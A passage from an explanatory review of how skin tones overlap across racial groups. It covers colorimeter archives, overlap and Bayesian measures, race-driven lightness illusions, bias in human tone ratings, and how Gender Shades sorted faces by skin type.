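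The median was 60.5% (54.5% to 63.6%). The Caucasian group had the largest range, at 222 cubes, and the African group had the smallest, at 97. Because the ranges differ in size, an overlap percentage is incomplete without naming the group it refers to. The Chinese and Caucasian groups share about 138 cubes, which make up 87.3% of the Chinese range but only 62.2% of the Caucasian one. The overlap between the Japanese and Caucasian groups makes up 90.0% of the Japanese range and 40.5% of the Caucasian one.

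The two methods largely agreed about which pairs overlap more (the correlation was 0.83), and Lu and colleagues take this as confirmation that both are reliable. However, both methods measure only whether a colour occurs in a group, not how common it is there, so they could agree closely and still give the wrong impression about frequency.

### How the sample affects the result

A larger comparison group makes a match more likely, even if the people in it are no more similar. Suppose that a particular skin colour would match a random reading from another group with probability p. If the readings are independent, the chance of finding at least one match among n readings is:

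chance of a match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a colour makes up one in a thousand readings in the other group, a sample of 929 readings, the size of the African sample, has a 61% chance of containing a match. For 4,112 readings, the size of the Thai sample, the chance is 98%. Readings from the same person are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but a large enough sample would contain a match for nearly every colour that occurs in the other group.

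Counting cubes has a similar weakness, as the Chinese and Japanese groups show. Their standard deviations are almost the same for lightness (4.3 and 4.2), redness (2.9 and 2.7) and yellowness (2.4 and 2.6), yet the published percentages imply that the Chinese group occupies about 158 cubes and the Japanese group about 100. This is most likely because the archive has nearly three times as many Chinese readings, which include more of the rare colours at the edges. The African group has the fewest readings of the eight, which may also help explain why it has the smallest range of colours even though its readings lie furthest, on average, from their group's average.

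The same problem arises when researchers compare generated images with real ones. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) explains that methods based on nearest neighbours tend to overestimate the range of a dataset around its outliers. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) adds that a few generated samples can "cover" a crowded region of the real data, so the score misses a large difference in frequency. Likewise, in the skin study, one unusually dark Caucasian reading could be the nearest match for dozens of African readings. Removing isolated cubes partly protects against this, but the nearest-match method has no equivalent step.

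The choice of body site also matters, because palms have much less pigment than the rest of the body and so differ less from person to person. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* reports measurements of four volunteers' fingers. On the back of the finger, their average ITA ranged from 19° down to −53°, or from "tan" to "dark". On the palm side, it ranged only from 24° to 8°. The volunteer with the darkest skin on the back of the finger had an ITA of 14° on the palm side, lighter than two of the other volunteers' palm sides.

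Lu and colleagues pooled readings from palms, inner arms and faces within each group. A dark-skinned person's palm can therefore match a lighter person's forehead, and the match counts as overlap between their groups. Variation across one person's body also adds to the apparent variation within the group. Neither effect is relevant to whether two people's faces have the same tone, which is usually the question for face analysis and generated portraits. The archive excludes participants whose readings differed by more than 15 between positions. This limits the problem, but it probably excludes people with dark skin and pale palms more often than others.

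Readings from a single site avoid this mixing. In *Unifying the spectrum*, Bernat, Bromberg and colleagues (2026) compared skin-tone scales using only the archive's forehead readings, and found that the Caucasian group differed in hue from other groups of similar lightness. They did not calculate what percentage of foreheads have a match in another group, so how much the mixing affected Lu and colleagues' results is unknown. Anyone with the archive could work this out, since each record lists the body site.

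Some of the measured difference between groups may also come from the laboratories' equipment, which would make overlap look smaller than it is. In tests for the archive, repeated readings of the same spot differed by no more than 0.4, but changing the size of the instrument's opening moved the reading by 2.5 to 3.0 on average, more than the limit of 2 for a match. The laboratories used openings of either 3 or 8 millimetres, and the data for most groups come from only one or two laboratories.

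### Populations missing from the archive

The archive's labels cover broader populations than the ones it sampled. Every African participant was measured at the University of Leeds in England, and the archive has no data on Africans living in Africa, according to its 2025 description. It therefore omits most of the range of skin tones within the continent. Adding the relatively light-skinned San of southern Africa would probably increase the overlap with Asian groups, while adding the very dark-skinned herders of East Africa would probably reduce it.

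The archive also lacks people of mixed ethnicity, many of whom would have skin tones between the averages of their parents' groups. When they identify with one of those groups, as many Black Americans with some European ancestry do, they increase the overlap between groups.

The South Asian group consists of Pakistanis, whose skin is lighter on average than that of many people further south. Basu Mallick, Iliescu and colleagues (2013), in *The Light Skin Allele of SLC24A5 in South Asians and Europeans*, measured the melanin index of 1,674 people in India and compared their results with published figures for other populations. A higher index means darker skin.

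| Population | People | Average melanin index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | 469 | 29.0 | 20–39 |
| Three farming castes, Andhra Pradesh (India) | 1,228 | 43.6 | 30–64 |
| African Americans | 232 | 53.4 | 32–80 |
| Kurumba, Tamil Nadu (India) | 39 | 56.1 | not given |
| African Caribbeans in Britain | 173 | 57.8 | 38–80 |
| Yadava, Tamil Nadu (India) | 30 | 57.9 | not given |
| Bougainville Islanders (Papua New Guinea) | 153 | 89.8 | 70–115 |

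The Yadava and the African Caribbeans have nearly the same average, and the Kurumba are slightly darker on average than the African Americans. The average Bougainville Islander is darker than the darkest African American or African Caribbean in the table. Small differences between rows may not be real, because different versions of the instrument do not give directly comparable readings, according to *The Admixture Structure and Genetic Variation of the Archipelago of Cape Verde*. The gap of more than 30 points between Bougainville and the African-descended groups is harder to attribute to the instrument.

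Bougainville belongs to Melanesia, a chain of islands north-east of Australia. Norton, Werren and Friedlaender (2015), in *MC1R diversity in Northern Island Melanesia*, describe striking differences in skin colour between neighbouring islands there, although all receive strong ultraviolet radiation. The review *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation* reports that heavily pigmented skin is also common among Papuans, Aboriginal Australians and several indigenous peoples of Malaysia and the Philippines. None of these populations is in the archive, so its figures for the dark end of the range probably understate how much African skin tones overlap with those elsewhere.

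### Three different claims

People who cite overlap between racial groups may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Overlap:** some tones occur in more than one group.
- **No unique tone:** every tone that occurs in one group also occurs in another.
- **Low diagnostic value:** knowing a person's tone barely changes the probability that they belong to a particular group.

Lu and colleagues show beyond reasonable doubt that skin tones overlap between groups. Even if their percentages are too high, the Chinese and Caucasian groups must share many tones, because their averages are close and the spread within each group is several times the gap between those averages.

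The claim that no tone is unique is much stronger, because a single exception would refute it. It also needs a tolerance for counting two tones as the same, such as a colour difference of 2, because sufficiently precise measurements would distinguish every person's skin. A tone is then unique to a group if it has no match within that tolerance in any other group. Lu and colleagues report matches for only one pair of groups at a time, but these results give upper limits. Since 98.4% of Chinese readings had a Caucasian match, at most 1.6% could be unique to the Chinese group. The corresponding limit for Caucasian readings is 7.7%. Many of these readings would probably have matches in the other six groups.

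Within the archive, unique tones are most likely among the darkest African readings, because no other group has an average nearly as low. But a tone that is unique among eight samples may still occur elsewhere. The Bougainville figures make it very likely that Melanesians have many of the same dark tones. "No unique tone" is therefore a reasonable conclusion about broad racial groups, but it depends on combining several sources, and nobody has tested it directly at both ends of the range.

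A group can have a unique tone even when tone is almost useless for predicting membership. Suppose that 1% of one group have a tone that nobody else has, while the other 99% have the same mix of tones as everybody else. For almost everyone, tone would be no help in telling the groups apart. Tone can also help predict membership when every tone occurs in both groups, since some tones might be a hundred times as common in one group as in the other. Measuring how well tone predicts membership requires knowing how common each tone is in each group.

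### Overlap that takes account of frequency

Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, describe a suitable measure, the overlapping index. It is the area that lies under both groups' frequency curves:

η = ∫ min[f_A(x), f_B(x)] dx

Here f_A(x) is how common the value x is in group A, and f_B(x) is how common it is in group B. At each value, the index counts only the lower of the two curves. It is 0 if the groups have no values in common and 1 if their curves are identical. If both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, it simplifies to:

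η = 2Φ(−|μ_A − μ_B| / 2σ)

where μ_A and μ_B are the averages and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The index also shows how well someone could guess a person's group from the measurement alone. With equal numbers in two groups, the best strategy is to guess the group in which the measured value is more common. This guess is wrong with probability η/2, so if the curves are identical, it is wrong half the time.

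The following figures use the L* averages and standard deviations from the archive and assume that L* follows a bell curve within each group. They come from the general formula because the standard deviations differ.

| Pair | Shared area (η) | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian and Chinese | 85% | 58% |
| Caucasian and Pakistani | 47% | 77% |
| African and Pakistani | 32% | 84% |
| Caucasian and African | 7% | 96% |

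Lightness is nearly useless for telling Caucasian from Chinese skin, but a cutoff at an L* of about 51 would distinguish Caucasian from African skin correctly about 96% of the time. Lu and colleagues' general conclusion that skin colour is a poor indicator of ethnicity therefore holds for only some pairs of groups.

Yellowness separates the Caucasian and Chinese groups better than lightness does, though their yellowness curves still share about 69% of their area. Combining lightness, redness and yellowness could reduce the overlap further and could not increase it. These results fit Bernat and colleagues' finding about hue. They also point out that ITA, which leaves out redness, makes several groups look more alike than they are. Even so, with a 69% overlap, a guess at which of the two groups a person belongs to would be right only about 65% of the time.

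The bell curve can be a bad approximation. Pastore and Calcagnì give the example of 81 students' exam scores, where the overlap between men and women was 91% using the bell-curve formula but 66% when they estimated the curves from the actual scores. The archive has far more data, but its readings come from several body sites and may not follow a bell curve. The contrast between 85% and 7% is much too large to result from this assumption, though either figure could be off by several points.

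### What one skin tone reveals

The same curves give the probability that a person with a particular tone belongs to each group. If the groups are equally large, Bayes' rule is simple:

P(group | tone) = frequency of the tone in that group / sum of its frequencies in all groups

In an equal mixture of African, Pakistani, Caucasian and Chinese people, someone with an L* of 50 has about a 20% probability of being African, 63% of being Pakistani, 10% of being Caucasian and 8% of being Chinese. These probabilities are the heights of the four curves at that point (about 0.0179, 0.0570, 0.0086 and 0.0069), each divided by their total of 0.0904. The table repeats the calculation for other tones.

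| L* | African | Pakistani | Caucasian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 97% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 45 | 58% | 41% | 1% | under 1% |
| 50 | 20% | 63% | 10% | 8% |
| 60 | under 1% | 16% | 36% | 47% |
| 65 | under 1% | 9% | 51% | 40% |

Before the skin measurement, each group has a probability of 25%. An L* of 35 raises the probability of the African group to 97%. An L* of 65 raises the probability of the Caucasian group only to 51%, because that tone is also common among Chinese people, but it almost rules out the African group. A tone can therefore make some groups unlikely while leaving several others possible.

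In this mixture, about 97% of people with an L* of 35 are African and about 3% are Pakistani. A dark tone can therefore be strong evidence of group membership without being unique to one group. The 97% depends on the far end of the Pakistani curve, where a bell curve is least trustworthy. But if the tone were three times as common among Pakistanis as the curve implies, the African share would still be 92%. Bell curves cannot show whether a tone is unique to a group, because they give every tone a nonzero probability in every group.

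The probabilities depend on how many people are in each group. According to the curves, an L* of 35 is about 35 times as common among Africans as among Pakistanis. In a town with fifty Pakistani residents for every African one and nobody else, a person with that tone would have only a 41% chance of being African, though this is still much higher than the 2% chance one would assume without seeing the person.

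These probabilities also change with the groups under consideration. Suppose a fifth group, as large as each of the others, has the same average and spread of lightness as the African group. The probability that a person with an L* of 35 is African then falls from 97% to 49%. Melanesians are a plausible example, since the Bougainville average of 89.8 on the melanin index is close to the 96.0 that Martin and colleagues report for Ghanaians. Dark skin is therefore strong evidence of African ancestry where few other dark-skinned groups live, but much weaker evidence worldwide.

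Some societies also draw group boundaries in places that produce more overlap. *Genomic Ancestry, Self-Reported "Color" and Quantitative Measures of Skin Pigmentation*, the study of Brazilian siblings, reports average melanin indices of 34.3 for people who called themselves White, 37.2 for Brown and 40.3 for Black. The standard deviations are between 2.6 and 3.8, so the White and Black curves share about 33% of their area, compared with 7% for lightness in the archive's Caucasian and African groups. The two figures are comparable even though they come from different scales, because stretching or compressing a scale does not change the overlapping index. The Brazilian figure is rough, since only 14 of the siblings called themselves Black, but it suggests that "White" and "Black" can be much closer in skin tone in one country than the corresponding groups are elsewhere.

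### Overlap in photographs

Groups generally overlap more in photographs than in instrument readings. Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) provide figures in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, which examines whether referees in the American women's professional basketball league called fouls differently depending on players' race and skin tone. They found a front-facing photograph, usually an official portrait, for each of 505 players who appeared between 2004 and 2014. They used software to measure the facial skin much as Thong and colleagues did, but averaged all five clusters of pixels.

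| Players | Number | Average L* | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 335 | 45.0 | 10.4 | 20.5–71.3 |
| Non-Black | 170 | 64.1 | 7.1 | 41.9–79.5 |

Colombe and colleagues describe the overlap as considerable. The two ranges share almost 30 points of lightness, from 41.9 to 71.3. If both groups follow bell curves, about 62% of Black players are lighter than the darkest non-Black player. But the curves share only about 27% of their area, so someone guessing a player's group from lightness alone could be right about 86% of the time if the groups were equally large. As in the archive, comparing ranges makes the groups look much more similar than comparing frequencies does.

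An overlap of 27% is still well above the archive's 7% for Caucasian and African skin. Part of the difference probably comes from the groups themselves, since the Black players are mostly American and the non-Black players include some whom the software classed as Asian or Latina. Photography probably contributes too, because variation in lighting, cameras and make-up would widen both curves and increase their overlap. The standard deviation among Black players is 10.4, compared with 6.7 for both the archive's African group and the Black volunteers in Iowa.

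Portraits taken under uniform conditions support this explanation. In the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own ethnicity, Thong and colleagues found that lightness alone distinguished Black subjects from White subjects. The boundaries became less clear when they added other groups. Indian subjects were also darker than most, though redder in hue than Black subjects, while Latino and White subjects had the same lightness. As in the archive, there was clear separation for one pair of groups and little or none for several others.

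Photographs from the web show the same lack of separation among lighter groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, plotted the ITA of faces from seven racial groups in a collection of 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr. They concluded that skin colour did not help to tell many of the groups apart, such as East Asian and White people. The lighting was uncontrolled and ITA leaves out redness, both of which would have hidden some of the difference between groups. But the archive's figures for Chinese and Caucasian lightness suggest that the difference was small.

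The basketball figures are further complicated because the players did not report their own race. An algorithm trained on the FairFace photographs assigned it. Kärkkäinen and Joo had labelled those photographs by asking three online workers to judge each person's race from the face, and accepted a label if at least two agreed. The algorithm therefore reproduces judgements about how people look. It sorts faces into either four or seven racial categories, and Colombe and colleagues counted a player as Black if the algorithm gave that label under either scheme.

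Race labels assigned by an algorithm could make the overlap in skin tone between groups look smaller than it is. If the algorithm relies partly on skin tone, it may classify a light-skinned Black woman as non-Black, which would remove a light tone from the Black group. Colombe and colleagues checked the labels by having a man and a woman classify everyone independently, with a third person settling disagreements. The human labels matched the algorithm's in 94.8% of cases, and the average lightness of each group hardly changed. However, the raters saw the same photographs and may also have been influenced by skin tone, so their agreement with the algorithm does not show how the players would have described themselves.

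## How racial categories change the skin tone people see

A face's race can influence how light or dark its skin looks to people, just as skin tone influences which race they see. This matters for fairness research because people judged the skin tones in many datasets by eye. The 2006 paper by the psychologists Levin and Banaji is about how race influences perceived skin tone, although Wilson and colleagues cite it as evidence that tones vary within racial groups.

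Levin and Banaji used grey composite portraits of a typical Black face and a typical White face. The two portraits had the same average luminance (the amount of light coming from an image), yet the Black face looked darker. *Is Low-Level Visual Experience Cognitively Penetrable?* (Bitter, 2014) describes their four experiments on this effect. In the first, people adjusted the luminance of one face until it seemed to match another. They set it too light when matching a White face and too dark when matching a Black one, and the effect was larger when the two faces differed in race.

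The second experiment showed all participants the same racially ambiguous face. One group saw it labelled "White" beside a Black face, and another saw it labelled "Black" beside a White face. Everyone then adjusted a plain grey patch to match each face, with the labels removed. People who had seen the ambiguous face labelled "White" chose a lighter grey for it than those who had seen it labelled "Black". This effect was larger than in the first experiment. A third experiment replaced the portraits with line drawings filled with a single grey, and the effect was smaller but in the same direction.

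In the last experiment, people pressed a button to indicate whether two faces were of the same race, and were told to ignore luminance. They generally took longer when the faces were closer in luminance. But they were slowest when the Black face was slightly lighter than the White one, which suggests that the two looked equally light at that point. Levin and Banaji concluded that people associate White faces with lightness and Black faces with darkness, and that these associations make the faces "appear lighter and darker, respectively, than they actually are".

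These experiments cannot show how much skin tone varies within real racial groups or how much the groups overlap, because the researchers controlled the luminance of every picture. People could learn to associate a race with a tone because average tones differ, however much tones vary within each race. The experiments therefore support neither of the premises for which Wilson and colleagues cite the paper. They do suggest caution about any evidence for those premises that relies on skin tones judged by eye.

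### Whether race or the pictures cause the effect

Two pictures with the same average luminance can still differ in other ways. Bitter discusses the objection that the White face had darker eyes, needed to make the averages equal. *The "face race lightness illusion"* (Laeng, Kiambarua and colleagues, 2018) describes a test with copies of the portraits so blurred that most observers could not tell the races apart. In four runs, 61% to 72% of the observers who saw no racial difference still judged the Black face to be darker, compared with the 50% expected by chance. At least part of the illusion may therefore come from details of these two portraits.

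Chang, Cheang and So (2018), in *Contextual Effects in Face Lightness Perception Are Not Expertise-Dependent*, used nine other faces: three Black, three Chinese and three White, all with the same average luminance and contrast. Their 46 observers, half of them Chinese and half White, adjusted one face to match another. The researchers calculated the error from the luminance (I) of the adjustable face and of the fixed one, called the standard:

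error = (I_variable − I_standard) / (I_variable + I_standard)

The standard face had a luminance of 6.89, so an observer who set the other face to 6.50, slightly too dark, would have an error of −0.029. Observers made the largest negative errors when they matched a Chinese or White face to a Black one. Chinese and White observers made similar errors, so greater familiarity with one group's faces did not seem to matter.

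This experiment also bears on a puzzle in the original results. Levin and Banaji's participants made errors even when both faces were of the same race. If Black faces look darker than they are, the distortion should affect both faces in a Black pair and cancel out, so Bitter takes these errors as a sign that some of the effect was a bias in how people responded. Chang and colleagues' observers made their smallest errors on same-race pairs, and these errors did not depend on the race, as one would expect if the distortion were in perception.

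Laeng and colleagues tested the original portraits online with 834 people from several parts of the world. For the 722 included in the main analysis, the table gives the percentage who chose the African face when asked which of the two was darker.

| Respondents | Number | Faces upright | Faces upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 64 | 86% | 70% |
| Asian | 242 | 73% | 60% |
| European | 416 | 78% | 71% |

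All three groups saw the illusion. Turning the faces upside down, which makes race harder to recognise, weakened the illusion but did not eliminate it. This is consistent with both race and the details of the pictures contributing.

In the laboratory, Laeng and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that people looked for longer at the brighter parts of the African face. Their pupils were also smaller than when they looked at the European face, so less light entered the eye, which could make the African face seem darker. People tended to call the African face dark when the faces appeared for 2.5 seconds, but not when they appeared for 140 milliseconds, which was too brief for people to look directly at them. Travers, Fairhurst and Deroy, in *Racial bias in face perception is sensitive to instructions but not introspection*, found that facial features had an earlier influence,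 affecting how people moved a mouse cursor before they had answered.

Some experiments avoid the problem of unequal pictures by keeping the picture the same and changing only what people know about the person. *Hearing in color* (Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues) did this in Natal, Brazil, by pairing faces with speech. Faces seemed darker when paired with an accent associated with low socioeconomic status than with a high-status one. The researchers had also repeated the comparison of Black and White faces there and found the same illusion as in the United States, although people often describe racial categories in Brazil as more fluid. *Race categories modulated the perceived lightness of faces* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also reports that race affects perceived lightness.

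A name can have a similar effect. In 2014, 560 American adults rated ten faces on a palette of 11 skin tones. Earlier participants had found each face about as likely to be White as Hispanic. The same woman might be called "Margaret" for one person and "Margarita" for another. With a Hispanic name, about a quarter of people rated the same face one shade darker, and the effect was larger for men's faces than for women's. The average difference was small, roughly a quarter of a shade, but the faces were ethnically ambiguous and the only cue was a first name.

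Philosophers disagree about whether such results show that beliefs change what people see. Bitter argues that the visual system could learn to link certain facial shapes with certain shades without beliefs about race. Finley (2022) argues in *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion* that thought does influence vision here. The dispute matters less for skin-tone data, because an annotator who chooses too dark a shade produces the same wrong label whether the error arose in seeing or in judging.

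### Skin tone and facial features as cues to race

Race can change the skin tone people see only if they identify someone's race partly from something other than skin tone, such as a name or the shape of the face. Researchers disagree about how much people rely on facial features and how much on skin to recognise race.

Perceived skin tone can be separated from perceived race by making a face look darker without changing it. Thirty-two Australian students rated computer-generated faces that appeared among either Black or White faces under the same lights. A face midway between Black and White looked about 8 points darker on a 100-point scale among White faces than among Black faces. The students also rated it about 8 points closer to typically White when it appeared among White faces, so looking darker had not made it look more Black. In *No role for lightness in the encoding of Black and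 White*, Gwinn and Brooks studied aftereffects, which are changes in how a face looks after someone has viewed other faces. They found aftereffects when the faces differed in their features, but not when they differed only in luminance.

Skin colour has much more influence on how people judge race in studies that vary it directly. Stepanova and Strube (2012), in *The role of skin color and facial physiognomy in racial categorization*, combined ten levels of skin colour with ten levels of facial features, from typically African to typically European. Skin colour strongly predicted how 250 participants rated the faces' racial typicality. Dunham, Dotsch and colleagues (2016), in *The Development of White-Asian Categorization*, describe their own earlier experiment with the same design, in which skin colour had about four times as much influence as features on adults' judgements of Black and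 White faces. Children below school age relied on skin colour alone. Dunham and colleagues expected skin colour to matter less when people distinguish White faces from Asian faces, because their skin tones differ less.

These findings may be compatible. Surrounding a face with other faces changes its apparent lightness only a little, whereas Stepanova and Strube varied skin from dark to light. A small change could have no effect on perceived race even if a large one is decisive. Facial features can also reveal a person's race when their skin tone is unusual for their group, as with a light-skinned Black person. Such people account for much of the overlap in skin tone between groups, so it matters whether raters see their tone accurately.

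### Human ratings compared with measured skin

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared raters' judgments of skin tone with colorimeter readings. They used the Monk scale and a ten-shade scale of their own, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, which they built from 2,517 readings of people's faces. On both scales, 1 is the lightest shade and 10 the darkest.

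In the first experiment, 1,747 people rated their own skin. At the same measured lightness, hue and other recorded conditions, Black participants chose a Monk shade 1.2 steps darker than White participants did. The differences for Asian and Hispanic participants were almost as large, at 1.2 and 1.1 steps, so White participants differed from all the other groups, not only from Black participants. Errors in the colorimeter readings could produce some false difference between groups with different average tones, but this would usually affect the comparison of Black and White participants much more than the others, because their averages are furthest apart.

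In the second experiment, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight other people, four Black and four White. The researchers chose these eight so that some Black and White subjects had similar measured lightness. After adjustment for measured colour, raters placed White subjects an average of 2.2 steps lighter than Black subjects on the new scale and 2.1 steps lighter on the Monk scale, equivalent to L* differences of 13.3 and 17.6 points respectively. On the new scale, every photograph of a White subject had an average rating below 4 and every photograph of a Black subject had one above 4, so the two groups' average ratings did not overlap even though their measured lightness did.

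Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed this bias. Black raters gave lighter ratings overall than White raters did, by the equivalent of 2 to 3 points of L*. The bias did not come from the photographs, because the lightness of the subjects' faces did not differ by race in the same way.

The estimates of 13.3 and 17.6 points are less certain than they might seem from the number of raters, because they depend on a statistical model that must separate race from sex, lightness, hue and colour strength using only eight subjects. One unusual face could change the result considerably. However, the subjects with similar measured lightness but different races provide direct evidence of a bias, in the direction expected from Levin and Banaji's experiments.

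### How biased ratings hide overlap

If raters see members of one group as darker than they are and members of another as lighter, their ratings will make the groups look more distinct. Suppose two groups have average L* values 14 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 7. The table gives the overlapping index (the area the two distributions share), again assuming bell curves. The added gaps of 6 and 13 points are roughly what Cook and colleagues found, on their own scale, for self-ratings and ratings of others, respectively.

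| Gap added by raters | Total gap | Shared area | Best guess of group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 32% | 84% |
| 6 points | 20 | 15% | 92% |
| 13 points | 27 | 5% | 97% |

A rating bias of 13 points would hide more than four fifths of the overlap in actual skin tone. This example assumes that raters shift everyone in a group equally, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Because this bias hides overlap, any overlap that still appears in human ratings is probably real, but a clear separation between groups may partly reflect the raters' bias.

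Ratings could also understate how much tones vary within a group. Laeng and colleagues describe a bias in which people perceive a wider variety of skin tones in their own ethnic group than in others. Annotators who all belong to one group might therefore record too little variation in other groups.

### How far annotators agree

Studies of annotators usually report agreement as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the people pictured and close to 0 when most of it comes from disagreement among raters.

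*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, a Google study, used trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines to rate skin tone on the Monk scale. Five people in each country rated every image. Agreement within countries, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was between 0.90 and 0.96 for well-lit portraits and between 0.82 and 0.95 for pictures of the same people in more difficult lighting. It was also high, at 0.88 to 0.91, for 86,809 faces in ordinary web photographs.

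Annotators in different countries gave systematically different ratings. In a smaller test with five professional photographers in India and five in the United States, the Indian photographers mostly chose shades 3 to 5 for one subject, while the Americans mostly chose 5 to 7. But the two groups differed significantly on only three images. The researchers suggest that people in different places have different ideas of what each shade means.

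When ratings from all the countries were combined, the median was within one shade of Ellis Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 subjects. But one Monk shade is equivalent to about 7 or 8 points of L* in Cook and colleagues' experiments, so two ratings can be within one shade of each other even when the skins they describe would look clearly different. Monk's labels are also an expert's judgements, not instrument readings, so comparing the ratings with them cannot reveal an error that Monk and the annotators share.

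A high intraclass correlation (ICC) does not rule out racial bias in skin-tone ratings. If all raters see Black subjects as darker and White subjects as lighter than they are, the subjects' ratings move further apart and the ICC goes up. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, raters had ICCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on the Monk scale, yet their ratings showed a racial bias of about two shades.

### Whether more raters, better scales and instruments help

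The Google researchers recommend ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, where the usual practice is three ratings. This reduces the influence of individual mistakes and of any one country's habits. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the raters have. If each rater's independent error has a standard deviation of σ, then for n raters:

typical error of the average ≈ shared bias ± σ / √n

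If individual ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of one shade, averaging ten raters reduces the random error to about 0.3 shades, and averaging 250 reduces it to 0.06. A two-shade bias that all raters share stays at two shades in both cases. Cook and colleagues had about 250 raters of various races for each picture on each scale, and the bias remained strong.

A better scale can reduce other errors. People matched measured skin tone more closely with Cook and colleagues' scale than with Monk's, especially for light skin. Racial bias was also smaller on Cook and colleagues' scale when measured in L* (lightness), though about the same in scale steps. When people rated their own skin, they chose shades 0.7 to 1.1 steps lighter with a white screen behind the palette than with a grey one, and the researchers recommend grey. Clearer instructions might reduce the racial bias itself,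 since Travers and colleagues report that it is sensitive to instructions.

A finer scale can lower agreement. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, had two raters examine patients at an American cancer centre. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.75 for the Monk scale, but only 0.45 for depth of colour and 0.37 for undertone on the 138-swatch guide that Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues also tried. When people used the Monk scale on photographs taken in white light, they chose shades 0.7 steps lighter on average than raters had chosen in person. With polarising filters, which reduce glare, the ratings were 0.15 steps darker.

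Instruments avoid the racial bias because they have no information about a person's race. They are also more consistent, with repeated colorimeter readings in Weir and colleagues' study having an ICC of 0.98. But readings from two instruments can differ more from each other than people's judgments differ from an instrument's reading. In the 2026 comparison by Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, the shade that participants and experimenters chose together from the 138-swatch guide differed from the Delfin colorimeter's reading by about 9 on average, while the gap between the two instruments was about 15.

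People in that study also tended to choose lighter tones than the instruments recorded. Seventeen of the 52 participants had "very light" skin according to the shade guide, compared with one according to the Delfin and none according to the Nix. The disagreements were larger for lighter skin. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues did not record participants' ancestry or ethnicity, so their results cannot show whether race affected the human judgements.

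When the people in photographs can no longer be measured, the alternative to human raters is software that measures apparent skin tone from the image. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, the apparent lightness of the same faces differed by about 23 points of L* between two cameras, while people's ratings changed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 points. Raters evidently allowed somewhat for over- and underexposure. Software can learn this skill from human ratings, but it may also learn the raters' racial bias. Showing raters only a patch of skin would hide the facial features that reveal race, but would also remove much of the information they use to judge the lighting.

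## Race and skin tone as stand-ins for each other

A fairness test compares how well a system works for different groups of people, so researchers must first decide how to define the groups. Variation in skin tone within racial groups is one of the main reasons they give for sorting people by tone instead of race. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) set the precedent in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female, and compared the results by sex and skin type.

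Gender Shades (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) classified faces by skin type instead of race for two reasons. First, people of the same race can look very different. Black Americans have many skin tones, so a test set of lighter-skinned Black people would not represent darker-skinned ones. Second, racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Buolamwini and Gebru also expected skin tone to matter because default camera settings suit lighter skin and can leave darker faces underexposed. They still considered race labels suitable for auditing systems that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

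Lighter-skinned faces made up 80% and 86% of two existing collections, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in six countries. A dermatologist assigned the final Fitzpatrick skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program misclassified in the spring of 2017.

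| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The programs classified 88% to 94% of all faces correctly, but they did much worse on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the test set and accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. The programs are long out of date, but many later audits have also sorted faces by skin type.

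### Skin type and ancestry in the same portraits

Buolamwini and Gebru asserted that skin tone varies within races but did not measure it. They did not record anyone's race, and they judged skin type from photographs. They also chose countries near the two ends of the skin-tone range to make the contrast between lighter and darker faces clearer. All the members of parliament from Senegal and Rwanda had darker skin, as did 79% of those from South Africa, 5% from Sweden, 1% from Finland and none from Iceland.

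As a result, about 97% of the darker-skinned members sat in African parliaments and about 87% of the lighter-skinned members sat in European ones, so skin type and continent almost coincide in this test set. A program that made more errors on facial features or hairstyles common in African countries, whatever the person's skin tone, would have produced much the same error rates as one that made more errors on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the programs' training data.

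Gender Shades largely ruled out another explanation for the errors, that the African portraits were worse photographs. The South African portraits had high resolution and consistent lighting, and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned people. In these portraits, the programs misclassified the gender of 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women, although there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women. But most of the lighter-skinned South African members of parliament were presumably White and most of the darker-skinned ones Black, so race and skin tone are still correlated in this comparison.

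Researchers would have to compare lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people within one racial group to separate skin tone from race. *Gender Shades* is strong evidence that sorting faces by skin type can expose serious failures, but much weaker evidence that skin tone itself caused them.

### Labels that mix race with appearance

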